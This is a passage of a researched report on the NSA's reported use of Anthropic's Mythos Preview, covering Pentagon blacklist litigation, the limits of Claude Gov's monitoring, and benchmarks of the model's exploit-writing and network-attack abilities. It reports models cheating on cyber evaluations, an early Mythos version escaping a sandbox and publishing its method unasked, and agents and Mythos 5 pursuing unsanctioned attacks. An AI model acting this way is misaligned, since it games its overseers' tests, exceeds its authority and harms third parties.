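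But the policy may not cover Mythos. It was an agreement with the partners whose platforms provided Claude to the Pentagon, and it was in force three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The NSA seems to have dealt with Anthropic more directly. The ruling mentions the NSA's use of Mythos, but it relies on news reports and does not discuss a contract.

Another possibility is that the NSA used Mythos under Glasswing's terms, since two officials said the tests of government systems were part of that programme. Anthropic announced Glasswing for defensive work, which would include the red-team tests but not the offensive work that the Financial Times described. If the newspaper was right, the NSA either had a separate agreement for the offensive work or had joined Glasswing on broader terms than Anthropic made public. Defense One mentioned "prior arrangements" in June and "carveouts"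 in August. Both sound like separate agreements, but neither phrase shows what the terms were. Different teams at the agency may also have worked under different terms.

Anthropic seems unlikely to have given the NSA the "all lawful uses" clause that it refused to give the Pentagon. The company had let its largest defence relationship collapse rather than accept that clause, and accepting it for the NSA would have meant conceding the point to an agency under Hegseth's command.

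Glenton argues that Anthropic seemed to be breaking its own rules by placing engineers at the NSA, since they prohibit using Claude to facilitate violence, develop weapons or conduct surveillance. But those are the company's general guidelines. The Pentagon's version had fewer restrictions and would have allowed helping with offensive cyber operations. The work fits poorly with how Anthropic presented Mythos in April, as a tool for defenders, although the company had disclosed its talks with officials about the model's offensive abilities.

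Anthropic might have trouble knowing whether the NSA keeps to the terms, whatever they are. The district court found that commercial Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, until Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Claude Gov has a weaker monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything or change how the model behaves, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

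If the NSA's Mythos is set up like Claude Gov, the agency's own lawyers and overseers would have to enforce a ban on mass surveillance. If the agency uses the model through Anthropic's commercial service, the company may be able to see more of what the agency does. Engineers inside the NSA would also see some of it, but only on their own projects, and secrecy rules would probably keep them from telling most of their colleagues.

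None of the sources described the NSA using Mythos to watch Americans. This is only weak evidence that it does not happen, because such a programme would be among the agency's most closely held secrets and the reporters were asking about hacking. Foreign surveillance is harder to separate from the uses the sources did describe. The NSA breaks into foreign networks largely to collect intelligence, so a flaw that Mythos finds in a Russian or Iranian system could lead to surveillance even if the model never reads an intercepted message.

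### Evidence for each kind of use

| Use | Who described it | Model | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive: looking for flaws in Microsoft software | Officials speaking to Bloomberg, as relayed by Curry | Mythos Preview | Fairly strong, though from one news report |
| Defensive: testing sensitive US government systems | Warner, citing Rudd; a US official, in KIRO 7 | Probably Mythos Preview | Strong that tests found flaws; weak that the model broke into almost every system |
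| Defensive: testing US military networks | Unnamed officials speaking to The New York Times, as relayed by Antipov | Several versions | Moderate |
| Offensive: adapting Mythos with the help of Anthropic engineers | Two people speaking to the Financial Times, as quoted by Glenton | Probably Mythos Preview | Moderate for the engineers' presence; weaker for what they worked on |
| Offensive: looking for weak points in foreign infrastructure | Unnamed officials speaking to The New York Times, as relayed by Antipov | Several versions | Moderate |
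| Offensive: breaking into or damaging a particular foreign network | No one has described a specific case | Unknown | Weak |
| Surveillance: analysing foreign intelligence | The NSA's cybersecurity chief, about AI in general, in DiMolfetta | None specified | No direct evidence for Mythos |
| Surveillance: mass surveillance of Americans | No one | None | No evidence |

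## What tests show about Mythos's cybersecurity abilities

The NSA's offensive and defensive sides both need to find vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. Defenders do this because trying to exploit a flaw is the surest way to learn whether it is dangerous. In spring 2026, Anthropic and the British government tested how well Mythos Preview could do this work, and academics built benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) hard enough to measure its ability.

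### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic published its results on launch day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put a program and its source code on a computer cut off from the internet, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability, and left it to read the code, run the program and test its guesses. They ran many copies of the model at once, each starting from a different file, and then had another copy check whether each reported flaw was real and important.

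The testers looked mainly for previously unreported flaws, since Mythos could not have memorised those from its training data. By their count, it found thousands of high or critical severity. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos found it in a search of a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total.

Human experts had confirmed far fewer flaws than the "thousands" Anthropic claimed. Security contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand, and in 89% of them they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating. The claim therefore depends on the unreviewed reports being about as good as the reviewed ones. That is plausible, because most of the flaws were memory errors, and software can check automatically whether those are real. But developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws by then, so Anthropic withheld nearly all the details,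 and outsiders could not verify much of the claim.

Mythos Preview improved more at writing exploits than at finding flaws. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already good at finding flaws but seldom managed to exploit them. Given flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash each model could cause on a five-level scale, where the top level meant full control of the program. Opus 4.6 got no higher than the third level, which it reached once. Mythos Preview took full control of ten up-to-date programs.

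Anthropic explains in the model's system card, a technical report published at launch, that the Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, which stops a compromised web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Almost all of the 181 successful runs also relied on the same two flaws. When the researchers removed those flaws, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Altogether it could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one.

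Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote exploit, because Linux has several layers of defence. It succeeded only with attacks that start from an ordinary account on the machine. Outside testers found that an early version could not discover a new way out of an up-to-date, properly configured sandbox.

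Most of these tests gave the model the source code, which an intelligence agency often lacks for the software its targets use. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview could also find flaws in a finished program by reconstructing approximate source code and searching it. They had found flaws this way in closed-source browsers and operating systems. They gave no success rate, so there is much less public evidence for this ability than for the model's work on open-source code.

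### The British institute's simulated attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that had access to the model before its launch, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* in April. The evaluation covers two kinds of test. The first was a set of short puzzles in which the model had to exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved the expert-level puzzles 73% of the time. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

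For the second test, AISI built a simulated company network and had the model attempt a 32-step attack, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. The institute estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. It could not finish an attack on a second network, which included industrial control equipment. Because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, the failure does not show how it would handle the industrial part.

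AISI soon received a newer version of Mythos Preview and tested it on the same networks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, reports that this version finished the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. The name "Mythos Preview" therefore covers versions with noticeably different cyber abilities.

Both networks were easier targets than a well-run real one. The model started with access, the networks had no human defenders or defensive software, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once inside, but AISI was not sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. For a spy agency, the lack of a penalty for alarms is the biggest gap in the tests, since its hackers usually want to stay unnoticed for months.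 The tests are closer to the work of the NSA's red teams, who can start with access to the network they are checking.

AISI's scores could be too high or too low. In July AISI announced that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, and taking shortcuts can raise a model's score above its actual hacking skill. AISI also capped how much text each model could process per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the cap, so it might have scored higher with a larger one.

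### Epoch AI's review of the evidence

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, weighs the public evidence available by June. It separates finding flaws from exploiting them and reaches a different verdict on each.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of how well models exploit security flaws. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

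Much of this lead came from new, harder benchmarks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Mythos Preview's results on two of them. ExploitBench consists of 41 past flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For 21 of them, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that could run any code the attacker chose. No other model did this with the same tools, though one did it twice with its own proprietary software. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 cases within two hours, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6, although the testers had switched off some of the usual protections. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself, but the academics behind ExploitBench checked the results.

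One of those academics, Seunghyun Lee, also studied how the model did it. In one case, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, while the publicly known ones depended partly on luck. It used an approach that Lee and another expert had once discussed but dismissed as too complex. Reliability matters in espionage because a failed attempt can crash the target and alert its owner.

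Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws. It counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations, which exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. The increase looks like the effect of Mythos Preview, but Glasswing's usage credits also let organisations search much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

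Mozilla's work on Firefox raises the same problem. Its developers fixed 271 flaws after searching with Mythos Preview, while an earlier two-week search with Opus 4.6 had found 22. According to PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found*, Mozilla credits both the better model and its own improved tools for running models at scale. Nobody has published a comparison that separates their effects.

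The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, benefited much less. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in their code and raised four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it did better than earlier tools. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs, and its developers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it, so there may have been little left to find.

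Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. Its clearer advantages over them were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. That saves time for the people who check the reports, and their time often limits how fast an organisation can fix its software.

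### The case that other models could do the same

Some security experts thought the excitement about Mythos Preview was misplaced. On 13 May the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already generally available, was just as good at finding vulnerabilities, and that a smaller, cheaper model could also match Mythos if the user gave it more help (Schneier, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*). The security start-up AISLE claimed that even small models, which anyone can download, recognised several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

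Events seemed to support the sceptics. Anthropic had expected other companies to need 6 to 18 months to release a comparable model, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Just over three weeks after the Mythos announcement, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for Mythos Preview, and had beaten it on a range of the shorter puzzles. AISI's May report lists 3 completions for GPT-5.5, the same number Mythos Preview achieved in April.

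Epoch AI replied that many of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave to Glasswing participants. Several of the benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference between the two models. On harder tests, the newer version was clearly ahead, as it was in AISI's May results, where Mythos Preview completed the company attack twice as often as GPT-5.5. By Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 was only about three months ahead of the trend. AISLE's result is weaker evidence than it seems, because recognising a flaw that someone has already publicised is easier than searching a large program without knowing whether it contains one.

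The sceptics therefore have a good case about finding flaws but a poor one about exploiting them. An agency that only wanted to scan its own code could have got much of the benefit from another model in May, but an agency that wanted working exploits had a stronger reason to want Mythos Preview.

Safeguards also affected what users could do with the models. OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version of GPT-5.5 and offered less restricted versions to vetted defenders. Axios reported that OpenAI was helping federal agencies sign up for these versions, so the government had another supplier, at least for defensive work. Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview for misuse but chose not to block requests automatically, so that trusted users could do security work without interruption. A user with access would have met fewer obstacles when asking it for an exploit than with most public models,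 regardless of the written terms.

### Rival and later models by autumn 2026

Anthropic said Mythos 5, released in June, scored "only modestly above" Mythos Preview on cyber tests. The company reported in a later system card that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.

Other companies caught up over the summer. In July, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) noted that four publicly released models from companies that keep their models' inner workings private had by then completed the 32-step attack. Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts. It never achieved full code execution on ExploitBench, where the strongest models now did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

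The NSA has to defend against anyone who uses Chinese models, so it matters to the agency how close those models had come to American ones. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies had found another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to be level with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested it more widely and found a lag of four to seven months, with GLM-5.2 performing about as well as Opus 4.6 on short tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. The two findings are compatible because older and cheaper models were already good at finding flaws. Anyone could download GLM-5.2 and remove its safeguards, but it lacked the exploit-writing ability that set Mythos Preview apart.

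By September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which did much better than Mythos Preview had in the spring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model got a perfect score on ExploitBench. The model was also the first that OpenAI (2026) rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model earns that rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

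GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on 41 old flaws but did less well on other targets. It scored only 39% on a version of ExploitBench built from flaws of the previous three months, the Italian site noze reports in *GPT-6 Astra*. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model left most medium and hard tasks unsolved when tested on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Mythos Preview had scored 29.2% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of complete simulated attacks.

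The results in the table come from different months, and the testers did not always use the same time limits or supporting software, so small differences mean little.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's 32-step attack, completed in full | 3 of 10 attempts in April; 6 of 10 with the newer version in May | 7 of 10 for the best model, per CAISI |
| ExploitBench | Full code execution for 21 of 41 flaws | Perfect score for GPT-6 Astra, per OpenAI |
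| ExploitGym | 157 of 898 flaws, or 17% | 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, per noze |
| CyScenarioBench | 29.2% | 36.7% for Mythos 5, per Epoch AI; 59% for GPT-6 Astra, per Irregular |

### The model's likely value to the NSA

In April and May the NSA had a good technical reason to want Mythos Preview, especially for work that needs exploits. An agency may know of far more flaws than its experts have time to write exploits for. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known flaws in Linux. It picked 40 that looked usable, and more than half of its attempts to write an exploit succeeded. An attacker could use such exploits against anyone slow to install updates, and a defender could use them to decide which updates are urgent.

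By autumn that reason applied to several models. An agency with a choice would probably want more than one, since different models may find different flaws. This fits with the NSA deputy director wanting access to "all the models". But the April results don't show that the NSA needed Mythos at the end of the year.

These tests all compared Mythos with other AI models, but the NSA would compare it with its own staff and tools, whose abilities are secret. The agency employs some of the world's best hackers and has been collecting exploits for decades. A model that amazes a software company might add little to what these hackers can already do, or it might add a lot by letting each of them work on many targets at once. Officials told Bloomberg in the spring that the model's speed and efficiency had impressed the agency, which is closer to the second possibility.

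The agency would also need to trust the model to do only what its operators ordered, because one unplanned intrusion might expose the rest of a secret operation or provoke another government. Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Mythos Preview escaped from a sandbox when a tester told it to, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic saw no behaviour this severe in the final version. But AISI later had a serious incident in which AI agents in a routine cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October AISI published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people rely on.

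Anthropic reportedly placed engineers at the NSA, who could have made the agency's copy of Mythos considerably more effective than the model was in public tests, much as Mozilla's own tools helped Mozilla's search. But on a classified network, the model might have had less computing power or no access to the online services it used elsewhere. The official who described the tests of sensitive government systems to the Associated Press did not give a success rate, compare Mythos with another tool or describe the defences it faced.

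## Whether the blacklist forbade the NSA's use in April 2026

When Axios reported on 19 April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, no order known to be in force clearly forbade it. A federal judge had blocked three of the February and March orders against Anthropic. That left the section 4713 designation, which restricts what the Defense Department buys, and a memo giving the department's units until 29 September to remove Anthropic's products. Neither clearly settles whether an agency could start using a new Anthropic model in the meantime, especially if it got the model for free.

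| Order | Whom it addressed | Status on 19 April |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive, 27 February | Every federal agency | Blocked |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Military contractors and the Pentagon | Blocked |
| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors, for national security systems | Blocked |
| Section 4713 designation, 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors | In force |
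| Removal memo, March, reissued 2 April | All Pentagon units and their contractors | In force, with a deadline of 29 September |

### The three blocked orders

Trump's directive had the broadest scope. He told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", which on its face included the NSA. He then allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies using the company's products, including the Defense Department.

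Hegseth's post was mainly a threat to other companies. He wrote that nobody who did business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". This could have affected the NSA indirectly, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Mythos Preview through their clouds and work for the military. Judge Rita Lin asked the government's lawyer about the ban at its first hearing, on 24 March, and the lawyer agreed that it had "absolutely no legal effect at all", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Asked why Hegseth had posted it, the lawyer replied, "I don't know." Hegseth also wrote in the post that Anthropic would go on serving the department for "no more than six months", a period that would have ended on 27 August.

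The section 3252 designation rested on a statute that defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary could "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The Secretary of Defense can exclude a risky supplier from procurements for such systems, which include those used for intelligence activities, military command and weapons. Much of the NSA's computing presumably fits that description, so this order came closest to covering the agency's own work.

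Even so, the exclusion had limits. Under the Pentagon's regulations, it extends to technology "purchased for inclusion in a covered system". The government's lawyer agreed at the hearing that a contractor could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, under a general licence to write software for a national security system. By the same logic, the NSA could perhaps have used Mythos Preview on a separate computer to check software for flaws, but could not have bought it for a classified network. This inference is shaky because the NSA's ordinary computers may themselves count as national security systems.

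Lin's injunction of 26 March stopped the Pentagon and 16 other agencies from carrying out Trump's directive, and stopped the Pentagon from enforcing Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. She did not list the NSA separately, but she bound everyone acting under the Pentagon's authority. Her seven-day delay gave the government time to seek an emergency stay from a higher court. The government appealed on 2 April without asking for one, so the injunction took effect that day. In response, the General Services Administration put Anthropic back on its platforms.

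The injunction gave the NSA no right to Anthropic's models. Lin wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) that the injunction "does not require the Department of War to use Anthropic's products or services". The department could still move to other suppliers by lawful means. The order put the NSA back where it had been before Trump's post on 27 February, when its superiors could allow it to use Anthropic's technology or tell it to stop.

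Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos before announcing it on 7 April. If the NSA tried the model before 2 April, all three orders were still in effect at the time, but no one has reported that it tried the model that early.

### The section 4713 designation

Section 4713 is part of a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) quotes its definition of the risk, which is that hostile actors will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" the technology. Section 3252 has similar wording but does not mention extracting data. More importantly, section 4713 applies to software and information technology services more generally, so Hegseth could use it to keep Anthropic out of ordinary office systems too.

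The statute lets the Secretary take several "covered procurement actions". He can exclude a supplier from contracts, find that it is not a "responsible source" and is therefore ineligible for contracts, or bar it from working as a subcontractor. In his notice, Hegseth invoked all of these powers against all of Anthropic's products, effective immediately. According to Anthropic's brief, the Pentagon told the appeals court that the company therefore "may not provide its products or services to the Department", and that contractors may not use them in their work for the Department.

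On 8 April three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case (*Order*, 2026). They had not decided whether it was lawful, and called the questions "novel and difficult". They expected Anthropic to suffer some financial harm that it could not recover, but gave more weight to the military's interest in not having to prolong its dealings with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a war. Eleven days later, Axios reported that the NSA, which is part of the military, was using Mythos Preview.

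The judges also asked both sides whether the government had "directed or taken specific covered procurement actions against Anthropic". They scheduled the hearing for 19 May, so in April the court reviewing the designation had not yet decided whether the designation had excluded Anthropic from anything.

In a filing three days after the Axios report, Anthropic wrote that the designation barred it from all existing and future work for the department, as either a contractor or a subcontractor. On its face, that would include supplying the NSA. Anthropic had a legal reason to read the designation broadly, since the court could review only procurement actions that the Pentagon had taken. But this reading is hard to reconcile with the company reportedly supplying the NSA at the time, unless Anthropic did not regard the NSA's access as a contract with the department or the Pentagon had quietly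 made an exception.

The designation concerned buying, but the same 2018 law also allows a separate kind of order that can require agencies to remove a product from their systems. Before recommending one, an interagency council has to assess the risk, consider milder measures and notify the supplier, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained in March. Anthropic's brief mentions only one earlier use of these wider powers, against a Swiss company with ties to Russia. The Pentagon's instruction to stop using Anthropic's products came from its own memo.

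### The removal memo

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed the first version of the memo in early March. The copy described in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* is dated 6 March, as is the one Anthropic cited to the appeals court, but Lin dated it 5 March. Davies wrote that Anthropic's AI presented "an unacceptable supply chain risk" on all of the department's systems and networks. Units had 180 days to remove it, starting with critical systems such as those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare.

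The memo almost certainly reached the NSA, which is a defence agency. *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), a notice from the defence contractor General Atomics, lists the memo's addressees as senior Pentagon leaders, the heads of the combatant commands, and the directors of defence agencies and field activities.

Davies allowed exemptions that only she could grant. She would consider them only for "mission-critical activities" that directly supported national security operations and had "no viable alternative", and a unit had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. In *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, Alper (2026) of Reuters also quotes her phrase "in rare and extraordinary circumstances" and describes the exemptions as a way to keep using Anthropic's tools after the phase-out ended.

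By 19 April, Davies had issued a newer version of this memo, stamped 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and so moved the deadline from 2 September to 29 September. It became public only in July, when Breaking Defense published *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The second memo repeated the first almost word for word but left out the statement that Anthropic was an unacceptable supply chain risk.

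The injunction probably explains the change, since it took effect on the same day. MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026) reports that the government told Lin in a compliance report that the Defense Department had sent its senior leaders a memo on 2 April and would "continue to transition from Anthropic to other AI providers". That memo was probably Davies's second. By dropping the language of the blocked designation, the department could present the removal as an ordinary change of supplier, which Lin had expressly allowed. The second memo probably kept the exemption clause, since little else changed, but Breaking Defense did not mention it.

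On 19 April the NSA therefore had more than five months left to remove Anthropic's products, and the rest of the department was moving slowly. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, had said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start replacing the Anthropic products used for operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Air Force did not issue its own removal order until 21 May. No detailed removal instructions from the NSA are public. If the agency moved as slowly as the Air Force, its staff may not have had any when Axios published its report.

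### Whether the phase-out covered a new model

The phase-out would clearly have allowed the NSA to keep using an older version of Claude in April. Whether it allowed the agency to use Mythos Preview is less clear, because Anthropic announced that model five weeks after the designation.

Trump's and Hegseth's statements suggest that they meant to protect existing use. Trump offered the six months to agencies "who are using" Anthropic's products, and Hegseth described the period as time for "a seamless transition" to another supplier. Adopting Anthropic's newest model seems inconsistent with that transition. Neither statement was enforceable by 19 April, but both are good evidence of what the Pentagon's leadership wanted when Davies wrote her memos.

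The removal memo is less clear. Anthropic's brief quotes an instruction to "discontinue all use" of its products, which sounds immediate. But the Pentagon went on using Claude in a war, so its leaders evidently read the 180 days as applying to use as well as removal. The passages that courts and the press have quoted do not ban installing another Anthropic product before the deadline. Davies ordered units to take Anthropic off their lists of approved products and vendors, which suggests they were not to make new purchases, but they had the same 180 days to do it.

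Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software. It trains a new model to replace the old one, and the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test the replacement before approving it, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its August ruling. A phase-out that allowed updates would therefore have allowed some new models. But the department does not seem to have been taking updates, since Axios reported at the end of April that it was not receiving the latest ones. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, was also not a routine replacement for the Claude models already in use.

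Hegseth's January AI strategy, which the injunction did not affect, does not settle the question either. It set a target of adopting new models within 30 days of their public release, but Mythos Preview was never publicly released. An NSA contract for the model without the "any lawful use" clause would have gone against the strategy, but the deadline for adding the clause was 8 July.

On balance, adopting Mythos Preview went against Hegseth's wishes and the purpose of the phase-out, but did not clearly break its terms. An official who wanted the model could have cited the September deadline to justify using it.

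### Whether free access counts as a procurement

The section 4713 designation took effect immediately, so the phase-out is a weaker defence against it. Whether that designation forbade the NSA's use depends on whether the agency procured anything.

The NSA may have had free access to Mythos Preview, but no public document establishes this. The August ruling cites Anthropic's statement that, in connection with Mythos, it had committed substantial resources "at no cost to national security customers". But those resources were for efforts to secure critical software, and the passage does not name the NSA or specify that access to the model was free. Other Glasswing participants received credits and had to pay once these ran out.

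If the agency got Mythos Preview for free and without a contract, the designation probably did not apply. The actions that section 4713 allows all concern contractors and subcontractors, so they are hard to apply to a free trial. If section 3252 had still been in force, it would have raised a similar doubt, because the regulation refers to items "purchased" for a system.

The designation can also reasonably be read to cover free software. The Pentagon told the appeals court that Anthropic could not "provide" its products to the department, and a company can provide something without selling it. Free software also usually comes with written terms, which may amount to a contract. If the designation did not cover free products, a supplier that really was dangerous could get around it by giving its product away, and Congress can hardly have wanted that. No court had ruled on the point by 19 April.

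How the NSA got access to the model could matter more than the price. If the NSA used it through a cloud company that it was already paying, that company might have been using an Anthropic product to perform a Pentagon contract, which the designation forbade regardless of how little Anthropic charged. A contractor's duties also depended on the clauses in its contract, and Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) found in July that different offices were sending contractors conflicting demands, some broader than those clauses required.

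It is also unclear whether the NSA could have used an older agreement. The appeals court wrote on 8 April that the department had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, and Anthropic said in its brief that these included the agreement worth up to $200 million. Yet the government later argued before Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not been terminated. If an agreement covering the NSA was still in force, the agency might not have needed a new procurement, though the designation also applied to existing contracts.

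None of this affects the removal memo. Its deadline applied to Anthropic's products on the department's systems, whether or not anyone had paid for them.

### Whether the NSA had a waiver

No waiver for the NSA has been made public. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Reuters in March to expect "a flurry of waiver requests", but there is no public list of who applied or what Davies decided. An exemption for an intelligence agency's hacking tools would probably be secret, so the lack of a public record is weak evidence that none was granted.

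The NSA would have had a decent case for an exemption. In mid-April no rival was known to write exploits as well as Mythos Preview, so the agency could have argued that it had no viable alternative for that work. Its case would have been weaker for using the model to find flaws, which older models already did well. It would also have had difficulty describing an experiment as a mission-critical activity. If exemptions were only for use after the deadline, as Alper's account suggests, the NSA did not need one in April.

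In August, Defense One mentioned "carveouts," which it described as arrangements with Anthropic. Such arrangements could relax the company's terms of use but could not exempt the NSA from a Pentagon order.

Hegseth or Davies could have resolved most of these doubts by approving the use, since the designation and the memo were the department's own decisions. If either did, the NSA had permission, whatever the department was telling everyone else. Otherwise, the most likely breach was of an internal instruction, and the NSA would have had to answer for it to the Pentagon. Procurement law would be relevant only if the agency had bought the model or got it through a contractor. There is no public sign that the Pentagon disciplined anyone.

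### After the deadline

The 180 days ran out on 29 September, so the NSA could no longer rely on that period to justify using any Anthropic model. The memo then required an exemption unless the Pentagon had changed the order, and no exemption or change is public. Lin had by then ruled the section 3252 designation unlawful, but the D.C. Circuit had upheld the Pentagon's other designation on 25 September, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The legal case for using Mythos was therefore weaker in October than in April.

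## What the courts made of the government's use of Mythos

In spring 2026 the Pentagon was telling judges that Anthropic was a supply chain risk while the NSA was reportedly using Mythos Preview. Other officials were working out how to adopt the model too, which Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) calls "an awkward needle to thread". The obvious inference was that the Pentagon did not believe its own warning, since a government that expects a company to sabotage its computers would not normally ask that company for its most powerful hacking tool.

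If this argument succeeds, it shows that fear of sabotage was not officials' real reason for excluding Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the company is trustworthy. Motive matters in court because federal agencies have to give their genuine reasons for important decisions. A judge who finds that the stated reason was a pretext can set the decision aside.

Judge Rita Lin ruled on the section 3252 designation on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under section 4713, which defines risk more broadly than section 3252. The Pentagon had built its case in both courts largely on one memo.

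### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the memo on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the four-page memo was the only analysis behind the section 3252 designation.

In the technical part of his case, Michael wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat if the company thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. He said the model could also "drift", or get worse, as Anthropic introduced new data. In his view, the Pentagon would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors (secret ways into a system).

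The rest was about trust. In Michael's account, a "potentially manageable" business problem became an unacceptable threat during the negotiations. He said Anthropic insisted on restrictions that went beyond the law and asked for "an approval role" in operational decisions, then used the talks for publicity and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Finally, he said, its leaders questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although their existing terms clearly allowed it.

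Michael explained two of these complaints in later court declarations. The "approval role" complaint came from a meeting on 4 December 2025 where, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. That is much less than a say in every operation, but a commander could reasonably object to phoning a supplier in the middle of an attack. The complaint about the military operation concerned a comment one unnamed Anthropic executive had made about it to a software vendor. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the operation. Nobody disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the designation, that the company had no objection to the operation.

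The government's lawyers also questioned whether Anthropic could be trusted. *Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ* (Setty, 2026) reported that on 6 May they told the appeals court that Hegseth had acted well within his discretion and had not retaliated against the company. They told Lin that, whatever the contract said, Anthropic could secretly change a model before delivery to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". At a hearing on 30 July, covered live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), they raised the related fear of undisclosed guardrails. They said the military could plan around the two red lines it already knew about, but might learn of a third only when Claude refused an order.

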